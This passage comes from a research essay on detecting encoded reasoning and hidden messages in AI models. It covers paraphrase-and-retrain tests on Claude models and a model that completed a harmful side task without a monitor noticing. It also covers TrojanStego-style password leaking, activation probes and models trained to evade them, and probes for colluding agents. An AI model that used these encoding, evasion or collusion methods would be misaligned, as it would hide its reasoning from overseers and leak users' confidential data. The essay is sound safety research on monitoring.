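1. Collect 10,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning that led to correct answers, from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them.
3. Train one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model (the model before it learned to reason at length) on the originals and another copy on the paraphrases.
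4. Compare the two copies' scores on MATH.

The paraphraser followed rules that standardised the style to ordinary English and common mathematical formatting, because the base model might struggle to learn an unusual style. Roger also dropped every pair in which the paraphrase was more than 25% longer or shorter than the original, which removed about 10% of the pairs.

The two copies scored nearly the same. Copies trained to write no reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly, so the benefit of the reasoning came from its content and not only from the extra computing time.

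Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. The latest of these results is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8. (A system card is the report that a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks.)

| Model | Pieces of reasoning | Paraphraser | Test problems | Paraphrased against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 10,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MATH | Very close |
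| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 9,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Internal maths set | Very similar |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | About 9,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Internal maths set | Very similar |

Anthropic shows the scores in charts. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, lists scores of 86.4% to 86.6% for the copies with original and reworded reasoning, and 16.3% for a copy with empty reasoning. If those readings are right, the reasoning raised the score by about 70 percentage points, and rewording it changed the score by 0.2 points at most.

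### What survives a paraphrase

Equal scores with original and paraphrased reasoning are good evidence against hidden content only if the paraphraser would have destroyed a code. Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had studied this earlier in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), where they trained models to use encoded reasoning and then tried paraphrasing as a defence. Under the right conditions, the best encodings they built could carry no more than about 3 bits per kilobyte of paraphrased text.

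A kilobyte is about 170 English words, so 3 bits per kilobyte is very little on a single page. But 10,000 words of reasoning could hold about 180 bits, more than a 128-bit encryption key. The estimate also applies only to the encodings that Roger and Greenblatt built.

Other encodings can get past any faithful paraphraser. Let M be the meaning of a text, and suppose that the hidden message S depends only on M. The paraphrase Z′ has the same meaning, so a reader can work out M from Z′ and then S from M. In the notation of information theory,

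I(S; Z′) ≥ I(S; M) = H(S),

where I is mutual information and H(S) is the size of the message in bits. The paraphrase has removed nothing. A paraphraser could remove the message only by changing the meaning, and that might damage the reasoning too.

One of Anthropic's examples shows that a paraphrase can preserve choices that could carry a hidden message. The task is to find the fourth corner of a rectangle from the other three. The model subtracts the first corner from the second, the first from the third, and the second from the third. It could have done these subtractions in any of 6 orders and reversed any of them, which gives 48 versions, enough to encode about 5.6 bits. The paraphrase keeps the original order and directions, so a message encoded in them would have survived, though nothing suggests that the model hid anything there.

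An overseer could sort independent steps into a fixed order, as with normalised code. Some choices will still be real mathematical decisions, such as which method to try first. A model that encodes a message in these decisions must sometimes pick a worse method to send the right signal.

A paraphraser can also preserve a code by accident. If a message were encoded in the choice between numbered and bulleted lists, a paraphraser that always swapped the two would reverse the code, but the message could still be recovered. Always using bullets or choosing at random would erase it. Anthropic's paraphraser both followed standard rules and varied its output randomly.

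A defender of the test can reply that the paraphraser needn't destroy the whole code. Suppose the code adds C points to the model's score, and rewording destroys a share r of that benefit. The score then drops by rC, so

C = drop / r.

If paraphrasing removes at least a fifth of the benefit a model gets from a hidden code, the full benefit is at most five times the drop in score. Mythos Preview's score dropped by 0.2 points, so under this assumption the code adds at most one point out of 70.

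This argument is reasonable, but it should use the largest drop consistent with the data, which may be bigger than the observed drop. Roger scored about 1,500 answers for each copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If both copies solve about 90% of the problems, chance could hide a drop of about 2 points, and the code could then be worth 10 points.

The share r is also uncertain. If a code repeats each bit several times, paraphrasing might remove a fifth of its marks and still leave the whole message readable. In that case r is close to zero and the bound is useless. The paraphraser's instructions also matter. Anwar and colleagues' rewording model closed the steganographic gap only when they rewarded it for making the text useful to an outsider.

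### Whether the base model learns the code

The test can also miss a code that the paraphraser destroys. The first copy of the base model benefits from a code in the original reasoning only if it learns the code from about 10,000 examples, while the reasoning model may have developed it over a much longer period of reinforcement learning. If the copy fails to learn the code, neither copy uses it, and their scores are equal.

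Comparing the first copy with the reasoning model that wrote the examples would help. If the copy does as well, it has learned whatever the reasoning model needed for these problems. If it does much worse, it may have failed to learn a code, but it may just as easily have failed to learn some ordinary skill.

Anthropic raises the subtler possibility that a code helps a model learn during reinforcement learning and then becomes unnecessary. Training on paraphrased reasoning would then produce a good model even though the original model had used a code. This would still be surprising, because the code would have been useful for learning but not for solving the problems afterwards.

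The 2026 tests used reasoning from earlier snapshots of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 because the procedure is expensive. Anthropic expects similar results from the final versions, since most of the reinforcement learning was done and a hidden code would probably develop gradually. That is plausible but untested, and the last part of training can matter. Farquhar and colleagues' loan model switched from a public signal to a private one when they trained it for longer.

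The most useful missing experiment is a positive control, in which an overseer plants a code in a model's reasoning, runs the whole procedure, and checks whether the score falls. Anthropic's 2025 post reports no such check. Without one, nobody knows how strong a code must be for the test to detect it.

### Maths problems and unwritten plans

All of these tests used maths problems without tools. A model has little incentive to hide its arithmetic, except perhaps to save space. The incentive to hide a plan to cheat is stronger, especially if training has penalised the model for writing such plans down. Because a hidden plan to cheat wouldn't raise a maths score, the score wouldn't drop if paraphrasing removed the plan.

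Such penalties can occur by mistake. Anthropic normally tries to leave reasoning out of the reward, but it found that technical errors had exposed Opus 4.8's reasoning to supervision in only about 0.1% of training episodes. It also ran several other tests of whether the reasoning had become harder to monitor. A paraphrase test on tasks where the model could cheat would address the worry more directly than another test on maths.

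The model may also leave the plan out of its reasoning. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on SHADE-Arena, where a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When the monitor could read its reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded in roughly 4% to 5% of attempts, more than any earlier Claude model. With more time to think, the earlier models mentioned the side task in their reasoning on nearly every attempt and the monitor caught them, while Mythos Preview's reasoning stayed on the main task. That reasoning contained no code for paraphrasing to remove. Anthropic likewise says of the paraphrase result that the likely absence of encoded reasoning does not mean the model writes down everything a monitor would need.

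### When the score falls for another reason

If the paraphrased copies had done worse, a hidden code would have been only one possible explanation. A paraphraser can also drop a step, introduce an error, or write in a style that is hard for the base model to learn.

Anthropic's examples contain errors of this kind. In one, the model correctly calculates that the cosecant of 330 degrees is −2, then writes "Actually, hang on" and checks its work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased this as "This is wrong", which turns an expression of doubt into a false statement. The copy of the model trained on such paraphrases learned to make similar false statements. On the same problem, it found the right sine and cosine but called them wrong, falsely claiming that the cosine had to be negative.

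The overall score hardly changed, so these errors did little harm here. They might do more on harder problems, and an overseer who looked only at the scores could mistake the drop for evidence that the reasoning contained a code.

A second version of the experiment shows how hard a drop is to interpret. Anthropic cut the reasoning into chunks, paraphrased each one separately with slightly different instructions, and trained copies of several base models on the result. These copies did worse, especially the small ones. Anthropic notes that the chunked paraphrases had a less consistent style, which could make them harder to imitate. But an inconsistent style is also better at breaking a code, because the paraphraser is less likely to replace each signal with the same substitute every time. The lower scores fit both explanations. (This version also kept the paraphrases that were much too long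 or too short. Anthropic says that the true drop is therefore slightly larger than its results suggest.)

Anthropic also deleted words at random, but the results were no clearer. Removing 5% of the words lowered the score slightly, and removing 20% lowered it a lot. The drop was about the same for the original reasoning and the paraphrases. If a fragile code had been important, the score would probably have fallen more for the originals, but the damage from missing words may have hidden a small difference.

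A comparison with innocent reasoning would separate some of these causes. Let A be a copy's score after training on original text and B its score after training on a paraphrase. The overseer would run the procedure on the suspect model's reasoning and on reasoning that is unlikely to contain a code, such as solutions written by people, and calculate

(A − B) for the suspect model − (A − B) for the innocent text.

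If paraphrasing lowers the score by 4 points on the suspect reasoning and by 3 points on human solutions with no hidden content, only 1 point of the drop might be due to hidden content. The human solutions have to be about as difficult and as long as the suspect reasoning, or the paraphraser may damage one more than the other.

### Strange words in o3's reasoning

OpenAI's model o3 sometimes writes reasoning whose meaning no paraphraser could reliably preserve, because nobody is sure what it means. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) contains passages that repeat words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" where their ordinary meanings don't fit.

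The odd words look like a code, but there could be other explanations. They might be a verbal habit that persisted through reinforcement learning because it did no harm. They might also be filler that gives the model more computation without carrying information, although counting to 3,000 was a poor substitute for reasoning in Anthropic's test. Or they might have become a private shorthand, which would make the reasoning hard to read even though nothing in training rewarded concealment.

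How much strange text should raise suspicion depends on how often it appears in models that don't use a code. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of models use a code, and that strange text appears in half of those and a third of the others. Finding strange text then raises the chance of a code only from 5% to about 7%. A well-hidden code would avoid odd words, so normal-looking text lowers the chance very little.

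A version of the retraining test could help show whether the odd words in o3's reasoning are useful. OpenAI could train one copy of o3's base model on the original reasoning, a second on reasoning with each odd word always replaced by the same substitute, and a third on reasoning with the odd words replaced at random. If the first two copies did equally well and the third did worse, the choice of odd word would carry useful information. If all three did equally well, the words would probably be noise or filler. Outsiders can't run this experiment because they don't have the base model or enough of the reasoning.

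### Which laboratories publish the test

Anthropic seems to be the only large developer that has published results from the paraphrase-and-retrain test, and it may have stopped publishing them. Three system cards released after Opus 4.8 list no section on the test: the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out in September.

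Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Jargon is no better evidence of a hidden code than o3's odd vocabulary, but it makes the reasoning harder to read, so a reader is less able to rule a code out.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a different kind of check, which uses maths and physics questions with only a few known routes to the answer. When a model answers correctly, a judge model looks for one of those routes in its reasoning. If none is there, the model must have found the answer some other way, perhaps through computation it didn't write down or through a code. Anthropic ran the check on Opus 4.8 and found that its reasoning contained a known route about as often as that of other recent Claude models, and more often when the model reasoned for longer. The check takes much less compute than retraining, but a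 model could state the expected route openly and still hide something else in the wording.

Anthropic also measures how well a model can control its reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding a certain word. Opus 4.8 was among the worst of the Claude models at this, which suggests it would have trouble deliberately disguising its reasoning, though a code that developed through training might not depend on this skill. Mythos 5.1 was among the best at controlling its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A paraphrase test on Mythos 5.1 would therefore be more informative than the one on Opus 4.8.

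## Reading a model's internal activations

The methods so far examine what a model writes or does. An overseer who runs the model can also examine the calculations that produce the text. A secret that is hard to find in the text may be easier to find in those calculations.

### A model that leaks what it reads

Suppose a bank runs an open model on its own servers so that confidential data never reaches another company. Before the bank installs the model, an attacker fine-tunes it to leak secrets. Whenever a prompt contains a password, the model writes a fluent answer whose words also encode the password. The bank publishes the answer or sends it to a customer, and the attacker decodes it without breaking into the servers.

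Meier and colleagues demonstrated this threat with TrojanStego, the system whose answers human readers could often pick out if they had been warned. It turns a four-letter secret into 32 bits. Each token in the model's vocabulary belongs to a group that stands for either 0 or 1, and the model has learned to choose tokens from the group that matches the next bit. Unlike the perfectly secure schemes, TrojanStego needs no special software to control word choice, because the behaviour is in the model's weights.

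The bank can inspect the model's internal processing, whereas Simmons's warden could not read the prisoners' thoughts. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and anyone who runs the model can save them. However well a secret is hidden in the output, it can only get from the prompt to the model's choice of words through these activations.

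### How often the secret gets through

In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) found that TrojanStego's messages were easy to decode because a token's group depends only on whether its vocabulary number is odd or even. A classifier without the key learned this rule from labelled examples and recovered every bit.

They then trained models whose groups depend on a secret random number, the key. Classifiers without the key did worse on these models, and the models mostly learned the new groups more easily. The table shows how often all 32 bits of a new secret came through correctly. LoRA trains a small add-on, while full training changes nearly all the weights.

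| Model | Training | TrojanStego's groups | Best result with secret groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 17% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full | 41% | 59% |
| Ministral 8B | LoRA | 24% | 43% |
| Ministral 8B | Full | 63% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | LoRA | 9% | 19% |

Even the low figures indicate a serious leak, because a model that sends 30% of secrets perfectly gets about 96% of the individual bits right if errors are independent.

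The leak also depends on the prompt. One Ministral model sent 75% of secrets correctly when it summarised Wikipedia passages, as it had in training, but only 2% when it followed other kinds of instruction. An overseer who tests a model with prompts unlike those in its training could easily mistake it for safe.

### What the text can still reveal

A bank could compare the suspect model's text with the original model's, but a difference would be weak evidence of a hidden message because fine-tuning for any purpose changes how a model writes. Westphal and colleagues report that perplexity and KL divergence rose in their models but stayed within the range typical of heavy fine-tuning. But they took that range from earlier work and measured KL divergence on only 20 prompts per model. A model fine-tuned on a similar amount of data, but not trained to hide messages, would have been a better comparison.

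They also calculate that a model could hide 10 bits in each token while its probabilities change by only about 0.026 nats. This example is unconvincing because it assumes that the token the model needs is always its second choice, with a probability of 30%. Hiding 10 bits requires 1,024 groups of tokens, and most groups would contain only unlikely tokens. The calculation also measures the probabilities before the software picks a token. If the software always picks the most likely one, a tiny change in the probabilities can change which word the overseer sees.

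An overseer who can choose the secret has a stronger test that uses only text: they could send the same prompt many times with one secret and many times with another. Wherever the two secrets have different bits, the model should draw its tokens from different groups. If 97% of bits are correct, the two token distributions at such a position would have a total variation distance of at least 0.94. In an ordinary model, changing an irrelevant secret should barely affect the next token. This test doesn't require the key, and comparing it with the methods that examine activations would be useful.

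### Fitting a probe

Westphal and colleagues trained activation probes, which are simple models that take activations as input, to find out how easily they could recover the secret from inside the model:

1. Make up 1,000 different secrets and add each to a simple prompt, such as a request for a short story.
2. Run the suspect model and record its activations at one layer while it writes 32 tokens.
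3. Use some of the examples to fit a linear map from the activations to a list of numbers that represents the secret.
4. Apply the map to the remaining examples, which contain new secrets, and measure how close its predictions are.
5. Repeat the procedure with the unmodified base model and compare the results.

Let h be the activations for one example and y the numbers that represent its secret. The third step chooses the map W that minimises

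Σ ‖Wh − y‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the error on the training examples. The second penalises large values in W, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method is called ridge regression. There are far more activations per example than training examples, so without the penalty the map could fit the training secrets perfectly by coincidence. Testing the map on new secrets shows whether the relationship is real.

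The score is the cosine similarity between the prediction Wh and the true y. It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The base model doesn't send the secret, but its score is usually above 0 because the secret is in its prompt too. A high score is therefore suspicious only if it is well above the base model's.

If the overseer knows the encoding, 32 simple classifiers can instead predict the individual bits. At the last layer, the classifiers were right 95% to 100% of the time for most of the compromised models and about 60% of the time for the base models. They were less accurate when both the code for the letters and the groups of tokens depended on a secret random number. Even in those cases, the probes for the secret itself, which can be used without knowing the encoding, scored higher on the compromised models than on the base model,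 though the difference was less clear for the fully trained Ministral models.

Training a model only to leak secrets also lowered its scores on standard benchmarks by 9 to 33 percentage points, which might make a customer suspicious. Adding ordinary instructions to the training data reduced this drop, but the probes still worked. The bit probes were at least 96% accurate in 15 of 16 cases, and the probes for the secret outperformed the base model in all 16.

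The last layer's activations largely determine the next token, so a probe might just learn to decode the message as the model writes it. To test this, the researchers trained models to scramble the secret so that even the intended receiver could not recover it. In the harder version, the similarity for Llama was still 0.42 to 0.49, compared with 0.34 for its base model. For Ministral, it was 0.51 with LoRA but 0.22 with full training, slightly below the base model's 0.25. The bit probes could distinguish only three of the eight scrambled models from their base models.

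The main gap is again the lack of models fine-tuned for harmless purposes. A company might train a chatbot to greet customers by name or repeat their order numbers. Such a model would also carry details from the prompt to its last layers, and a probe for those details might flag it.

### Prompts that leave less room to hide

*Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The secrets could be any four printable characters, about 81 million possibilities. The paper also added a second probe, a small neural network that can detect relationships a linear map would miss.

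The test flagged a model only if its score was above the base model's normal range at every layer checked. The range at each layer was estimated by repeatedly fitting probes to the base model, and had a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. That rate does not measure how often the test would flag innocent fine-tuned models.

The first set of compromised models sent 38% to 62% of secrets without error. The linear probe caught every model except Qwen3 14B, and the neural network caught every model except Llama 3.1 8B, so together they caught all five. The researchers then trained models against linear probes alone. These models evaded both kinds of detector and still sent 58% to 79% of secrets without error.

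The researchers changed the test prompts to expose the payload again. The original prompts varied widely in wording and subject, while the new ones followed one template, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", with only the action and the object changing. Each test used 2,000 prompts, and the researchers increased the number that followed the template from 250 to 2,000 in steps of 250.

As that number rose, the probes recovered more of the secret from the compromised models. The scores were clearly distinct from the base model's for all five models and both kinds of probe. The researchers show the scores only in charts. They checked that the models were still sending the secret accurately in response to these prompts.

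### Why the template works

A model can hide a bit by mixing it with something else. Let S be a secret bit and N a bit that depends on how the user happened to word the prompt. Suppose the model's activations contain N and a third bit, A, which is 1 when S and N differ:

| Secret S | Wording N | Stored bit A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If S and N are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, neither A nor N alone gives any information about S, but the two together determine it. A linear probe that receives both still can't recover S, because no weighted sum of A and N separates the rows where S is 0 from those where it is 1. But if every prompt has the same wording, N never changes, so A either always equals S or always equals its opposite. A simple probe can then learn the relationship from a few examples.

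Westphal and colleagues prove a general version of this. They divide the model's activations into a part N that depends only on the wording of the prompt and a remainder R. If R looks exactly like the base model's activations for the same subject, then the secret must lie in the combination of R and N.

Their argument also limits how much the model can hide this way. R and N together determine the output, so they must contain all but δ bits of the secret. N can supply at most as many bits as it has uncertainty of its own, which leaves

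I(S; R | C) ≥ H(S) − δ − H(N | R, C).

The left side is the information R contains about the secret when the subject is known. With 81 million equally likely secrets, H(S) is about 26.3 bits. If each subject could appear in 20 equally likely wordings, N could hide at most 4.3 bits, and at least 22 − δ bits would remain in R. A fixed template allows only one wording per subject, so N can hide nothing.

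The inequality doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will find the remaining bits. The model could, for example, mix the secret with the subject, which still varies in the template. An overseer could prevent this by keeping the whole prompt fixed and changing only the secret.

The experiment is better evidence that the detection method works than for this explanation of why it works. Using similar prompts also removes much of the irrelevant variation from the activations, which could make a weak signal easier to find even if the model had not mixed the secret with the wording. The researchers controlled for changes that affect the base model equally, but this would not rule out a weak signal that only the compromised model has. They also did not train models to evade probes on the template prompts.

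### Probes for collusion

An overseer can also use a probe to look for a type of behaviour without knowing a particular secret. Rose and colleagues built NARCBench to test whether probes can detect colluding groups of agents. Its main part contains 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes on a decision. In the colluding version, two of the agents have a private channel for planning and instructions to push through a bad option.

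The researchers trained a linear probe to separate colluding agents from honest ones and then combined the four agents' scores. One method takes the highest score. Another sorts the scores from s₁, the highest, to s₄ and calculates

½(s₁ + s₂) − ½(s₃ + s₄).

The first method should work well when one agent stands out strongly, and the second when two agents each stand out slightly. No method was best for every model and task.

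| Test | What was new to the probe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Committees | The subject area | AUROC of 1.00 for all four models |
| Six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review | The subject and the structure of the task | Best method caught 38% at a 1% false-positive rate (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Blackjack with hidden signals | The task and the signals | AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 with the best method for each model |
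| Agents that approved each other's work without instructions to collude | The task and the cause of the behaviour | AUROC of 0.49 to 0.73, depending on the method |

Performance therefore fell sharply on some unfamiliar tasks, but not on blackjack, the one with hidden messages. Each of the 20 colluding games used a new code, hidden in ordinary table talk, so the result is impressive for a probe that had been trained only on committees. But an overseer would not know in advance which method would work best, and with only 20 honest games, even a perfect score is compatible with a false-positive rate of about 14%.

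The last row is harder to interpret. A software fault prevented the agents from checking each other's work properly, and in 229 of 480 rounds at least one of them approved the work anyway. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of these approvals may have been due to poor judgement rather than collusion.

### Instructions and decisions

In the committee and blackjack tests, only the colluding agents had instructions to collude, so a probe could do well by detecting the instructions, whether or not an agent followed them. Mohsin and Rahman tested this with the agents mentioned earlier that received the instructions but refused to collude. A probe trained in the same way as NARCBench's could not separate these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46).

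Adding refusers to the training data raised the AUROC to 1.00, but the refusers' prompts contained an extra note saying they had declined. When the researchers removed the instructions, the note and the private messages and ran the model on the same public replies, the AUROC fell to 0.61, which showed that the probe had relied mostly on the prompt.

They also trained a probe on agents that had all received the same prompt and decided for themselves whether to collude. This probe kept an AUROC of 0.73 when the instructions were removed, so the activations seem to contain some information about the decision. It was still weak as an alarm. Before the vote, the best version caught 45% of attempts in committees and 49% in a second task about reviewing code, at a 1% false-positive rate.

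A fine-tuned model like TrojanStego may have no suspicious instruction in its prompt, so another of their experiments is more relevant to that threat. They fine-tuned agents on colluders' replies and compared them with agents fine-tuned on honest replies, a control missing from the studies of leaked secrets. A probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.995, although its training data included no fine-tuned agents. But at the threshold chosen on the earlier data, it also flagged 21% of the discussions with honestly fine-tuned agents and 28% of those with the base model. An overseer would need to set a new threshold for each model, using examples known to be innocent.

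These agents had learned from examples of collusion, and the style of those examples may also have left a trace in the weights, which the probe could detect instead of a goal. On released examples of agents that had started colluding without instructions or such training, the probe did no better than chance, while a simple classifier that counted words had an AUROC of 0.89.

### Who can use a probe

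To test whether a model is leaking a secret, an overseer needs the model's weights, a guess at what the secret is, and a version of the model they trust.

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* used test prompts that introduced each secret with the same label as in training, such as "secret:" or "Key:". A real overseer wouldn't know which label, if any, triggers the leak, and so would have to guess that as well as the secret. Testing 20 guesses, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would give a model that leaks nothing about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent.

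A bank that hires a contractor to fine-tune an open model is in a good position to check the model's activations for signs of hidden messages, because it has the weights, knows which information it wants to protect, and can download the original model for comparison. The comparison would be much less useful if an attacker had altered the original before its release, because both versions might leak the information.

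A developer that tests its own model for encoded reasoning has the weights but may not know what the model is hiding. For example, there is no list of known secrets to compare with the strange words in o3's reasoning. The developer can use an earlier version of the model as the baseline, but that version might already contain a code that developed gradually during training.

| Overseer | Weights | A secret to test for | Trusted baseline |
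|---|---|---|---|
| Company using an open model that someone else fine-tuned | Yes | Yes, for its own data | Usually the original model |
| Developer testing its own model | Yes | Often not | An earlier version, if it is clean |
| Outside auditor | Only if the developer gives access | Depends on the audit | Only if the developer provides one |
| Customer renting a model over the internet | No | Yes, for its own data | Usually not |

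Collusion probes need examples of collusion and activations from every agent they check, but they don't need a particular secret. When agents belong to different companies, each company can usually probe only its own. An overseer without access to the models would have to rely on messages and behaviour, as in Denamganaï's market. A customer worried about leaked passwords could still try the text-only test with two chosen secrets, since it requires only sending prompts and reading the answers.
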